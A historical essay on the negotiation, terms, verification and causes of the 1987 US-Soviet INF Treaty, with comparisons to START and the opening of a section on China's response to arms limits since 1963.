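NATO's missile deployments and Ronald Reagan's military build-up were separate programmes, but the popular account, in which Reagan built up American forces and the Soviets came to terms, merges them. NATO decided to deploy the missiles under President Carter, more than a year before Reagan took office in January 1981. The decision specified the number of missiles and tied them to an offer of talks. Reagan then began a much larger expansion of American military power, which included weapons such as the B-1 bomber that had no particular connection with the SS-20. In March 1983 he added the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting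 down ballistic missiles, and he consistently refused to bargain it away.

Beth Fischer, another contributor to the volume by Gassert and colleagues, argues that Reagan meant his build-up to get the Soviets to negotiate and to make deep nuclear cuts possible. He may well have intended this, but the INF Treaty did not limit the build-up. It removed only 3 or 4 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and the American ones were the missiles NATO had ordered in 1979 and some old Pershing IAs. So even if the NATO missiles persuaded Moscow to sign, it does not follow that the general build-up helped.

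### The zero option and the walk in the woods

Reagan's opening position, announced on 18 November 1981, was that the United States would cancel its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. He had reportedly asked his negotiators for a proposal that would fit into one sentence and sound "like real disarmament". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, supplied the proposal, which became known as the zero option. According to Gottemoeller, Perle thought the Soviets would never accept it.

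The United States then had no missiles of this class in Europe, while the Soviet Union had hundreds of warheads on such missiles and was still deploying SS-20s. Soviet officials were angry that Reagan wanted them to give up existing missiles in return for the Americans giving up ones they had not yet built. When formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November, they proposed instead to limit each side to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in or near Europe by 1985, and 300 by 1990. They wanted British and French nuclear forces to count towards the Western total, which would have left no room for the new American missiles.

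The Americans refused to count British and French weapons, because those governments controlled them independently and were not taking part in the talks. They also refused to include aircraft, which they needed mainly for conventional war, and rejected a limit that covered only Europe, since the Soviets could move SS-20s there from Asia. Moscow would not accept a single new American missile in Europe. The delegations presented their cases on Tuesdays and Thursdays and then talked less formally over coffee, but made little progress.

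In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried to find a compromise without asking permission. On what became known as the walk in the woods, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed a limit of 75 launchers each in Europe. The Americans would have only cruise missiles, four to a launcher, and the Soviets would have SS-20s with three warheads each, giving the Americans 300 warheads and the Soviets 225. In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II, which was much faster than a cruise missile and harder to defend against. The Soviet Union could also keep up to 90 SS-20s in Asia.

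Both governments rejected the formula. The Pentagon objected that the Soviets would keep ballistic missiles in the region while the Americans could have none. Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow's lack of interest mattered more. The two governments never discussed the formula in the formal talks, so nobody knows what either would have accepted if the other had agreed.

### The first missiles arrive

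Early in 1983 the United States stopped insisting on zero and proposed an interim limit of up to 450 warheads for each side, counted worldwide, with zero as the eventual goal. In the autumn it lowered the figure to 420. The Soviets then offered to remove 572 warheads if NATO cancelled its 572, which they called equal reductions. Since only the Soviets had missiles in place, they would have kept the rest of theirs and the Americans would have had none. NATO, which had asked for equal limits, rejected the plan.

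Meanwhile, huge crowds in Western Europe were demonstrating against the missiles, and women protesters surrounded the British air base at Greenham Common. According to Bohlen and colleagues, most analysts believed that Moscow was waiting for this opposition to stop the deployment. It did not, and the first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983. The Soviet delegation stayed in Geneva until the first Pershing IIs began to arrive in West Germany, then walked out on 23 November, as the Soviets had said they would. They also broke off the talks on long-range nuclear weapons.

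There were no INF talks in 1984. The Americans kept installing missiles in West Germany, Britain and Italy, and Moscow threatened unspecified "analogous measures". Five years after the dual-track decision, both sides had more missiles in the region and no agreement to limit them.

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

By the end of 1984 the Soviet government was hinting that it wanted to return to negotiations. In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to hold three parallel sets of talks, on INF, long-range weapons, and defence and space. The talks began in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The Soviets wanted progress on all three subjects together and hoped to restrain SDI, while the Americans wanted a separate INF agreement. At first the Soviets still insisted on no American INF missiles in Europe.

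That autumn Gorbachev began to change the Soviet position. He suggested that an INF agreement might not have to wait for agreement on the other subjects under negotiation. He was also willing to reduce the SS-20s facing Europe to 243 and to let the United States keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a limited time, but no Pershing IIs. The Americans countered by proposing a limit of 140 launchers for each side in Europe and proportionate cuts in Asia.

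Accounts differ on when Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons. Bohlen and colleagues write that he declared them "off the ledger" on his trip to Western Europe in October 1985. But the narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) describes a Soviet plan from the same autumn that still allowed enough SS-20 warheads to match the combined American, British and French total. Gassert and colleagues date the concession to 1986. He probably dropped the demand in stages.

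In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, with a first stage that would include the INF missiles in Europe. Several of Reagan's advisers dismissed this as propaganda, but Reagan's diary shows that he liked it (National Security Archive, 2016). His formal reply in February, however, took up only the part about INF. He proposed first limiting each side to 140 launchers in Europe, then cutting the remainder by half, and eliminating them everywhere by the end of 1989. Both leaders now proposed zero INF missiles in Europe, but they still disagreed about Asia and SDI.

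Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 and settled most of the INF question. Each country would keep 100 intermediate-range warheads worldwide and none in Europe. The Soviets would keep theirs in Asia and the Americans in the United States. The Soviets also accepted on-site inspection in principle. But Gorbachev had presented INF, long-range weapons and missile defence as a single package, and he insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology once it worked but refused this limit, and the two leaders left without signing anything.

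### Gorbachev unties the package

On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed to "untie the package", according to a record of the meeting published by the National Security Archive (2019). Two days later Moscow announced that it would sign a separate INF agreement, although the United States had not accepted any new limit on SDI in exchange. Historians still dispute Moscow's reasons. On 4 March the United States presented a draft treaty based on the Reykjavik numbers, with detailed rules for inspection.

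The remaining argument was mostly about shorter-range missiles, which had played little part in the original quarrel. These could fly between 500 and 1,000 km, and from Eastern Europe they could hit many of the same targets as the SS-20. The Soviet Union had deployed them, while the United States had not. When Shultz visited Moscow in April, he demanded the right to build up to the Soviet number. Gorbachev answered that he would rather scrap the whole class. He even agreed to include the new SS-23, which Soviet officials said could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the definition. The concession angered many Soviet officers.

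Some officials in NATO governments worried that removing so many missiles would weaken the link between Europe's defence and American nuclear forces. But the alternative was to deploy new American missiles to match the Soviet ones, and after the protests of 1983 few European leaders wanted another deployment. NATO governments accepted the proposal in June. On 22 July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads he had planned to keep in Asia, and the agreement became a worldwide ban on both classes of missile.

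The Soviet Union also wanted West Germany to scrap its 72 Pershing IAs, whose warheads were under American control, but the United States would not negotiate over an ally's missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on 26 August by announcing that West Germany would dismantle them once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed theirs. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for keeping some INF missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

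By then the two sides had deployed fairly similar numbers of intermediate-range missiles. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), the inventory attached to the treaty, lists 429 deployed American missiles on 1 November 1987, made up of 120 Pershing IIs, including spares, and 309 cruise missiles. None were yet at the Dutch base. The Soviet Union had 470 missiles. The entries for each base add up to 243 SS-20s in the west of the country and 162 in Siberia, and the other 65 missiles were old SS-4s. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet missiles could deliver 1,280 warheads and the American ones 429. Six years earlier, Reagan had offered to cancel a planned deployment in exchange for Soviet missiles, but now he could offer to remove missiles already deployed.

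### What the two countries destroyed

The treaty banned both classes of ground-launched missile, along with their launchers and supporting equipment and structures. Neither country could build or test such missiles again. Both had to reduce to zero, but the Soviet Union had much more to destroy. Gassert and colleagues give the figures by type.

| Class of missile | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
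| Intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 169 Pershing IA | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 |
| Total destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |

These numbers add up, and they match the subtotals in the National Security Archive collection. The November 1987 inventory differs by a few missiles because it was taken earlier, and the two governments updated it before destruction began. The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Of that difference, 788 missiles were in the shorter-range class, which the negotiators dealt with in the last year of talks. The other 212 were in the class that NATO had worried about in 1979.

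The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave each country three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and 18 months to destroy its shorter-range ones. After 29 months, each side's remaining intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads in total, with no more than 180 of those on deployed missiles. Both countries had to reach the same levels at the same time, whereas destroying missiles one for one would have left the Soviets with a large surplus until the end. Crews crushed, burned, blew up or sawed apart the missiles, and in the first six months each country could also get rid of up to 100 by launching them unarmed. The Soviets eliminated their last SS-20 on 11 May 1991.

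The treaty did not require either country to destroy its nuclear warheads. Crews could remove them, along with the guidance systems, before a missile reached the elimination site. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that the Pershing II's warhead was about to return to Europe inside a new bomb. The treaty also did not limit missiles on ships or aircraft.

### How each side could check

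American governments had asked for on-site inspection in arms treaties for more than 30 years, and the Soviets had nearly always refused. A 1986 agreement let foreign officers observe military exercises, but it led to only five inspections in 1987. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries could carry out more than 340 in the first year, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), a history written for the American inspection agency.

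The United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of where every missile and launcher was. In July and August 1988, teams of ten inspectors checked the lists, with the right to visit 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Other inspectors watched the missiles being cut up or burned, and returned to confirm that each base had closed. Both countries also needed the consent of the countries that hosted their missiles, so the United States signed an agreement with the five allies concerned, and the Soviet Union signed one with East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

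Inspections at short notice made it risky to hide anything. Each country could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. A team gave 16 hours' notice but did not name the site until after it had landed. The hosts then had one hour to stop the removal of any missiles or launchers from the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Inspectors could examine any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. Each country also had to leave its demolished launch structures visible to satellites for six months, unless inspectors had already visited.

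The hardest problem came up in the last weeks of the negotiations, when the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 was almost identical to the first stage of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. They made both at the same factory in Votkinsk. Bohlen and colleagues think that this could have wrecked the treaty. To solve this, the two sides agreed to let up to 30 American inspectors live at the factory and watch its gates day and night, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

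The total ban made verification simpler, as Gottemoeller points out. If each side had kept 100 warheads, an inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was permitted. With a limit of zero, any SS-20 found after the deadline was a violation. The missiles were also large, unlike AI chips, and needed special launchers and trained crews, so a secret force would have been difficult to keep ready for use.

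In July 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

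## Why the Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's new intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own, and the Soviets refused. Six years later they signed a treaty based on the same principle and gave up even more, because the treaty also covered shorter-range missiles. Supporters of negotiating from strength credit the missiles that NATO deployed in between. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with unusual ideas about security, and historians still argue over which mattered more.

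### The case for strength

George Shultz, who became Secretary of State in 1982, believed that a treaty required a build-up first, because Moscow would not otherwise reduce its SS-20s. If you negotiate without strength, he said, "you are going to get your head handed to you" (quoted in Kieninger's study of his diplomacy). He called the arrival of the first missiles in November 1983 "the Pershing moment" and considered it a turning point in the Cold War, because the Soviets had tried and failed to divide NATO. But he thought strength was pointless unless a country used it to gain something, so he kept looking for ways to talk to Moscow.

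Each side's offers fit his view fairly well. Before the deployment, Moscow had some reason to hope that Western protesters would get NATO's plan cancelled without any Soviet concessions. After 1983 that hope was gone, and NATO had missiles in place that it could offer to remove.

The Soviets were particularly afraid of the Pershing II, which could reach its targets within minutes. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviets saw it as the "ultimate decapitation weapon", able to kill the country's leaders before they could respond. American specialists said that it lacked the range and accuracy for this, but the Soviets never believed them. While preparing for a summit, Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". His supporters in the military accepted unequal cuts because the treaty would remove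 the American missiles they considered most likely to start a general nuclear war.

This is the best evidence that strength led the Soviet Union to sign, because it comes from inside the Soviet government and concerns the missiles that the treaty banned. But it describes NATO's missiles succeeding as a bargaining chip more than the Soviet Union yielding to superior power. NATO never matched the Soviet Union in warheads of this class, and it had tied its missiles to an offer of talks from the beginning. Soviet fear of the Pershing IIs was a reason to sign only because the United States was willing to give them up.

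Some historians make a broader claim, that Reagan's whole policy toward the Soviet Union worked. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, counts John Lewis Gaddis, Hal Brands and William Inboden among them. They rely on two presidential directives from 1982 and 1983 that set out a plan to build up American strength, push back Soviet expansion, encourage change inside the Soviet empire, and negotiate. Events followed roughly that order. Leffler is sceptical. He points out that in November 1983 Reagan's senior officials agreed over breakfast that they should not seek military superiority or try to bring the Soviet system down. He also doubts that the approach was new, since Acheson and many of his successors would have said that they too combined strength with negotiation. The directives are evidence of what American officials wanted, but explaining why Gorbachev agreed requires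 Soviet evidence.

### A disarmament plan from the General Staff

Soviet military thinking began to change well before NATO's deployments. In 1968 and 1972, General Staff analysts studied how Warsaw Pact armies would advance across central Europe after nuclear weapons had been used there. Official doctrine called for 150 km a day, but the analysts found that even 50 km was impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. By the mid-1970s, Savranskaya and Blanton write, war planners had realised that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out the Pact's advantage in conventional forces. The planners could not say so openly, because Communist Party doctrine required them to plan for victory.

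If nuclear weapons cancelled the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, removing them from Europe would restore it. By the spring of 1985, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, had officers secretly working on a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons. They had a draft by the summer but held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November. Gorbachev liked the plan and made it public in January 1986. The officers thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, but that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would keep the stronger conventional army.

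Richard Perle had reportedly also expected Moscow to reject the zero option. Officials in both capitals had therefore written disarmament proposals that they thought the other side would turn down, but Reagan and Gorbachev were sincere about them. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev thinks that adopting a proposal from the General Staff also let Gorbachev "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts.

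Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in his diary that January that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race no matter what. Chernyaev thought he could take the risk because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". This is close to the opposite of Acheson's theory, in which a rival makes concessions because it is afraid. It is also hard to reconcile with the image of American missiles as a gun at the temple, though Gorbachev may have thought a deliberate attack unlikely and still disliked having the missiles a few minutes from his cities.

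In March 1987 the Soviets proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the Americans were willing to accept on their own territory. This suggests that Gorbachev was not giving way under pressure, since a government doing so does not usually offer more than the other side wants.

Gorbachev also had to bypass his own generals. When he agreed in April 1987 to include the SS-23 (Oka) missile, he left Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting with Shultz. Akhromeyev joined after the talk had moved on to other weapons, and the next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed in the middle of Moscow. Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov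 with someone more loyal.

The concession was somewhat less generous than the generals claimed. Savranskaya and Blanton found a paper, prepared for a meeting of senior officials in October 1987, that put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 km, within the range the treaty covered. The drafters advised against telling the Americans. Even so, the dispute shows how much the treaty depended on Gorbachev. A leader who deferred to his defence ministry would probably have signed a narrower treaty, or none at all.

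### Protesters, money and Reagan

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, argues in the Boston Review that the protesters deserve much of the credit. Reagan recalled that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night Reagan announced it, Assistant Secretary of State Richard Burt told the campaigner Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that the administration had taken the idea from the banners at her movement's demonstrations. Granieri adds in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told colleagues the month before that they might need a bold plan "to capture world opinion".

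Western governments had spent years defending the zero option to their voters, so they could not easily drop it when Gorbachev accepted it. Shultz thought a reversal would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, who disliked the idea, later admitted that she had gone along with it in the hope that the Soviets would never accept.

The movement therefore helps to explain why the treaty set the limit at zero, but is less useful for explaining why Moscow agreed. The protests probably made Soviet leaders more stubborn in 1983, and if they had stopped the missile deployment, the United States would have had nothing to trade. Wittner's best Soviet evidence comes from February 1987, when Gorbachev told the Politburo that offering a separate INF deal would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He may have meant it, though politicians also say this kind of thing about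 decisions they made for other reasons.

The peace movement's effect on West Germany is clearer. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, finds that the movement failed to stop the missile deployment but turned the public towards disarmament. By the summer of 1987, Helmut Kohl faced a possible majority in parliament against keeping West Germany's Pershing IAs, which helps explain why he gave them up. Gassert leaves open whether the protesters or Gorbachev had changed German minds.

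The Soviet economy was also in trouble. According to Patman (1999), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of ‘New Political Thinking’*, official growth fell from 7.8 per cent a year in the late 1960s to 2.5 per cent in the early 1980s, and the CIA put the later figure at 1.9 per cent. Estimates of the military's share of national output ranged from 15 per cent to more than 25 per cent. In May 1987 Gorbachev warned the Politburo that if the country insisted on matching the Americans rifle for rifle, "we can forget about building socialism".

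This explains why he wanted to end the arms race, but it does not explain the INF Treaty very well. The Soviet Union had already paid for its SS-20s, and destroying the Okas would cost more money. Growth had also been slowing since the 1970s, when Brezhnev was deploying SS-20s as fast as the factories could deliver them. American pressure did not at first make Moscow spend less. Michael MccGwire, whose work Patman discusses, found that Soviet planners responded to Reagan's build-up by scheduling a rise of about 40 per cent in military spending for 1986 to 1990.

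Reagan's wishes mattered too. During his presidency he called for the abolition of nuclear weapons about 150 times, according to Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces*. He believed the Soviets had little incentive to negotiate until America rebuilt its strength. Fischer thinks he was wrong, because the Kremlin already had military and financial reasons to want an end to the arms race. But a government can want that and still refuse to scrap its best missiles, and no Soviet leader before Gorbachev offered to give up all the SS-20s in Europe.

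Leffler thinks that Reagan's sincerity mattered more than his weapons. At the end of the Reykjavik summit, Reagan pleaded with Gorbachev to allow tests of missile defences as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, but Chernyaev believed that Gorbachev decided at that moment that things would "work out" between them. Gorbachev also thought that an anti-communist of Reagan's standing could win support at home for a deal, and he was right. Many conservatives attacked the treaty, and National Review called it "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover, but the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

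In the simple bargaining model, the side with the advantage signs only if it fears the race more than it values its lead. Reagan feared the race even before he had any new missiles, but it is less clear that his colleagues did. Weinberger later cited the treaty as proof that a country could negotiate from strength, and said he had proposed it himself, but Perle remembered Weinberger resisting the zero option because "he was afraid the Soviets would accept it". An administration run by people with that worry could have deployed the same missiles without signing a treaty.

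### What Soviet witnesses remembered

Soviet officials gave contradictory accounts of how American pressure affected Soviet policy. Chernyaev thought that Reagan's rhetoric and rearmament had perhaps "played no role whatsoever" in Soviet decisions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". In 1999 Gorbachev said of Reagan's missile defence programme, "We were not afraid of SDI". But Patman quotes several generals and KGB officers, most of them from interviews for a 1994 BBC series, who said that the programme had alarmed the leadership and exposed how backward Soviet technology was. Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, said that competing with it "was beyond our power". Leffler agrees with those who deny that the pressure worked, but he concedes that there are many statements like Gareev's.

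Gorbachev's circle had an interest in presenting the concessions as a free choice, and the officers may have found it easier to blame American technology than their own mistakes. Records from the time are more reliable, and they do not support the strongest denials. In March 1986 Gorbachev urged the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI", which suggests that the fear was real. But the General Staff's archives are still closed, so historians know a good deal about what Gorbachev's advisers thought and much less about how the military weighed the Pershing II.

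Patman's explanation fits both kinds of testimony. He argues that American pressure worked through a struggle inside the Communist Party that began when Brezhnev died in November 1982. Hardliners such as Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then Chief of the General Staff, wanted to answer Reagan with more weapons. Reformers, including Gorbachev and his ally Alexander Yakovlev, replied that Moscow had helped create the problem by deploying SS-20s and invading Afghanistan, which turned Americans against détente and helped Reagan get elected. When NATO deployed its missiles despite a long Soviet campaign to stop it, the old policy looked foolish. Ogarkov lost his post in 1984, and the following March the Politburo chose Gorbachev by a slim majority.

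In Patman's account, the missiles influenced Soviet policy more by discrediting the people who had chosen to confront the West than by frightening the leadership into settling. Sergei Chugrov, a Soviet journal editor, told Patman that without an adversary like Reagan the old system could probably have struggled on for another ten years. That is one man's guess, and much of Patman's case rests on timing, because the reformers rose while the pressure was high. His explanation also requires that reformers already held senior positions and could benefit when confrontation failed.

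### Three turning points

The explanations lead to different expectations about three events: the Soviet walkout from the Geneva talks in November 1983, the change of leader in March 1985, and the decision in February 1987 to stop linking an INF treaty to missile defence.

| Explanation | Walkout, 1983 | New leader, 1985 | Separate INF deal, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's missiles | Hard to explain, unless pressure takes years to work | Should make little difference | Explains the wish to be rid of the Pershing II |
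| New thinking | Expected, with the old leaders still in charge | Should make the most difference | Expected |
| Peace movement | Explains why Moscow held out beforehand | Should make little difference | Gorbachev mentioned world opinion |
| Economic strain | Hard to explain | Helps a reformer to win | Explains the wish for better relations, but not the choice of missiles |
| Reagan's wish for disarmament | Hard to explain, since he had proposed zero in 1981 | Gives him a partner | Explains why the Americans responded quickly |

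The walkout is evidence against the view that the missiles were enough. Moscow first responded to them by leaving the talks and deploying more of its own. It agreed to return in January 1985, when Konstantin Chernenko was still in power and Reagan had just won a second term. Patman sees this as part of a steady improvement that had started under Andropov, and pressure may well have brought the Soviets back to the talks. But they began to soften their terms only that autumn, after Gorbachev took over.

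Gorbachev's "new thinking" fits all three events, partly because the idea is flexible. Historians often infer his beliefs from the concessions those beliefs are supposed to explain. It also leaves open what he would have done about the SS-20s if the United States had had no Pershing IIs to remove in return.

Yakovlev settled the matter in 1987 with an argument based mainly on US politics. Gorbachev's main aim was a treaty that would halve long-range weapons while Reagan was still president. In a memorandum of 25 February, Yakovlev argued that, given the strength of the Republican right and the coming presidential election, Gorbachev would have to sign a separate INF agreement soon to get the bigger treaty in time. The Politburo agreed the next day.

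Reagan also needed an agreement. Whatever NATO's military position, he was politically weak when the breakthrough came. The Iran-Contra scandal had broken a few months earlier, when it emerged that his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the money to rebels in Nicaragua. In December 1986 he noted in his diary that 60 per cent of Americans did not think he was telling the truth. Granieri argues that neither these short-term troubles nor Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons would have produced the treaty alone.

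### The programme Reagan would not trade

If American strength in general persuaded Moscow to settle, SDI should have helped a great deal. The Soviets had given up on a national missile defence in the late 1960s, and SDI threatened to start a contest in the technologies where they were furthest behind. Shultz called it "the ultimate bargaining chip". It probably helped restart the talks in 1985, since the Soviets returned to Geneva partly to restrain it.

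But Reagan refused to give up SDI. Several of his advisers, including national security adviser Robert McFarlane, wanted to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles. Reagan thought it would be immoral to trade away something that might protect people from nuclear attack. He expected defences to make nuclear missiles useless, so that both countries could abolish them. He also offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but Frank Carlucci, a later national security adviser, finally told him to stop because Gorbachev did not believe him.

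Gorbachev's insistence on limits to SDI held up the treaty for at least four months after Reykjavik, and perhaps for a year or more. Fischer blames Gorbachev for tying the treaty to something he could not get, and Reagan for rejecting a restriction that would have required him to give up very little, since SDI research was realistically going to stay in the laboratory for about two decades anyway. Shultz later said that agreeing would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest". SDI also gave Soviet hardliners a good argument against cutting anything.

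Gorbachev dropped the condition, which was the decisive Soviet concession, after his government had become less worried about SDI. Soviet scientists had considered building space-based weapons themselves in the late 1970s and knew how difficult it was. They advised that SDI was unlikely to work any time soon, and that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with inexpensive countermeasures if it ever did. By early 1987, Savranskaya and Blanton write, the fear of a first strike from space had faded. Patman believes SDI still helped the reformers in 1983 and 1984 by showing how far the country had fallen behind. If so, SDI helped bring about the treaty, though it also delayed the agreement later.

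### Lopsided terms in START

Reagan's refusal to limit missile defence delayed an agreement, but the United States got the INF Treaty without such limits, and then START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of those negotiations, compares what each side wanted in 1985 with what the treaty said.

| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | START, 1991 |
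|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No link to START | New limits | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Cut by half, from 308 to 154 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban if range exceeds 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban if range exceeds 600 km | Separate pledge to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones each, without inspections |
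| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The Soviet Union won only the last point, and even there it had to keep the missiles in small areas that made them easier to find. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", meaning that neither should be tempted to strike first. The Americans applied the idea mainly to the heavy SS-18, the core of the Soviet force, and said much less about their own increasingly accurate submarine missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

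The treaty nominally limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules allowed more. For example, it counted a B-52 bomber as carrying 10 cruise missiles, though the bomber could carry 20. By an internal Soviet estimate, the rules would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

The United States pushed for limits where it was behind and resisted them where it was ahead. Congress had repeatedly refused to fund Reagan's new land-based missile, the MX, and eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 he wanted, according to Wittner in the Boston Review. Shultz said he had a strong reason to press for START because the country basically could not deploy such missiles. But American officials considered sea-launched cruise missiles "too valuable to trade away", much as the Pentagon had in the 1970s.

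Strength can therefore win one-sided terms, but the Soviet Union of 1991 was an unusual opponent. Its economy was collapsing, and Gorbachev hurried to settle the last disputes before a meeting of the leading industrial countries in London, where he hoped for aid. He knew the bargain was uneven and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He also thought small nuclear advantages meant little when each country could destroy the other. The arms control historian Michael Krepon described him as willing to make large concessions "in a currency he didn't believe in". Some of his diplomats even welcomed the cuts to heavy missiles, because missiles in fixed silos had become easy targets.

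Some of these agreements lasted longer than others. START ran its full term, to December 2009. Its successor, START II, signed in 1993, favoured the United States much more. It would have abolished all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, in which Russia was strong, while still allowing them on submarines, where the United States was stronger. It never took effect. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and Russia renounced START II. That same year, however, President Vladimir Putin accepted a new ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for each country, and the New START treaty of 2010 still restricted offensive weapons and left missile defences unrestricted. Russia rejected the most lopsided of these agreements but went on accepting others that were useful to it. It is harder to say whether the unequal cuts contributed to the collapse of the INF Treaty, since 26 years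 passed between its signing and the first formal American accusation of a Russian violation.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Pressure alone was not enough to produce the INF Treaty. Andropov and Chernenko faced the same Pershing IIs as Gorbachev, but neither accepted a treaty that would have removed all Soviet SS-20s from Europe.

Pressure may still have been necessary. Without American missiles on the ground, Gorbachev would have had little to show his generals, who were already angry, in return for giving up the SS-20s. But he sometimes made cuts without asking for anything in return. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did. He might eventually have scrapped the SS-20s in the same way, as an expensive mistake by his predecessors.

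Nobody can say how much the missile deployment and the change of Soviet leader each contributed to the treaty, because there is no case of Gorbachev dealing with a NATO that had not deployed, or of an older kind of Soviet leader living with the Pershing IIs for another ten years. Two of Gorbachev's Politburo colleagues, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, might have led the country instead, and Patman finds it hard to imagine either of them following the same path. If he is also right that American pressure helped the reformers to win, then the two causes were not independent. The Pershing II is the strongest evidence for those who cite the treaty as proof that strength works, because Moscow feared the missile and Washington was prepared to destroy it.

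## How China has responded to arms limits since 1963

China has refused most of the arms limits Washington wanted and accepted a few, even though its nuclear force has always been far smaller than that of the United States or the Soviet Union. If rivals accept limits because they are weak, China should have accepted them more readily than the Soviet Union, which had more long-range missiles than the United States by the 1970s.

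Two explanations are plausible. China may refuse limits while it is still building the weapons it thinks it needs, and join once it has them. In that case, pushing it further behind delays agreement. Or it may sign when staying out does it too much harm, in which case pressure works.

### Refusing the 1963 test ban

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and China had none. Six days later Beijing proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. As a first step, countries would close their foreign military bases and end all nuclear tests, including those underground, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

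China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, called the test ban "a big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly.

Beijing risked little by proposing total abolition, since nobody was likely to agree. But its complaint was partly justified, because the treaty let the three countries keep improving their weapons through underground tests. China was also only about 15 months from its own first nuclear test. In the bargaining model, a rival that expects to catch up refuses to freeze the gap, however far behind it is.

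China was already under heavy American pressure. Sha Zukang, who later led its test-ban negotiations, recalled nuclear threats from both superpowers and more than three decades of sanctions. "That forced China to have a little bit of nuclear weapons ourselves," he told Heilmann (2016) in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*. This is an imperfect test of whether pressure works, because Washington had imposed the sanctions for other reasons. Signing would not have ended them, so China faced no added sanctions for refusing.

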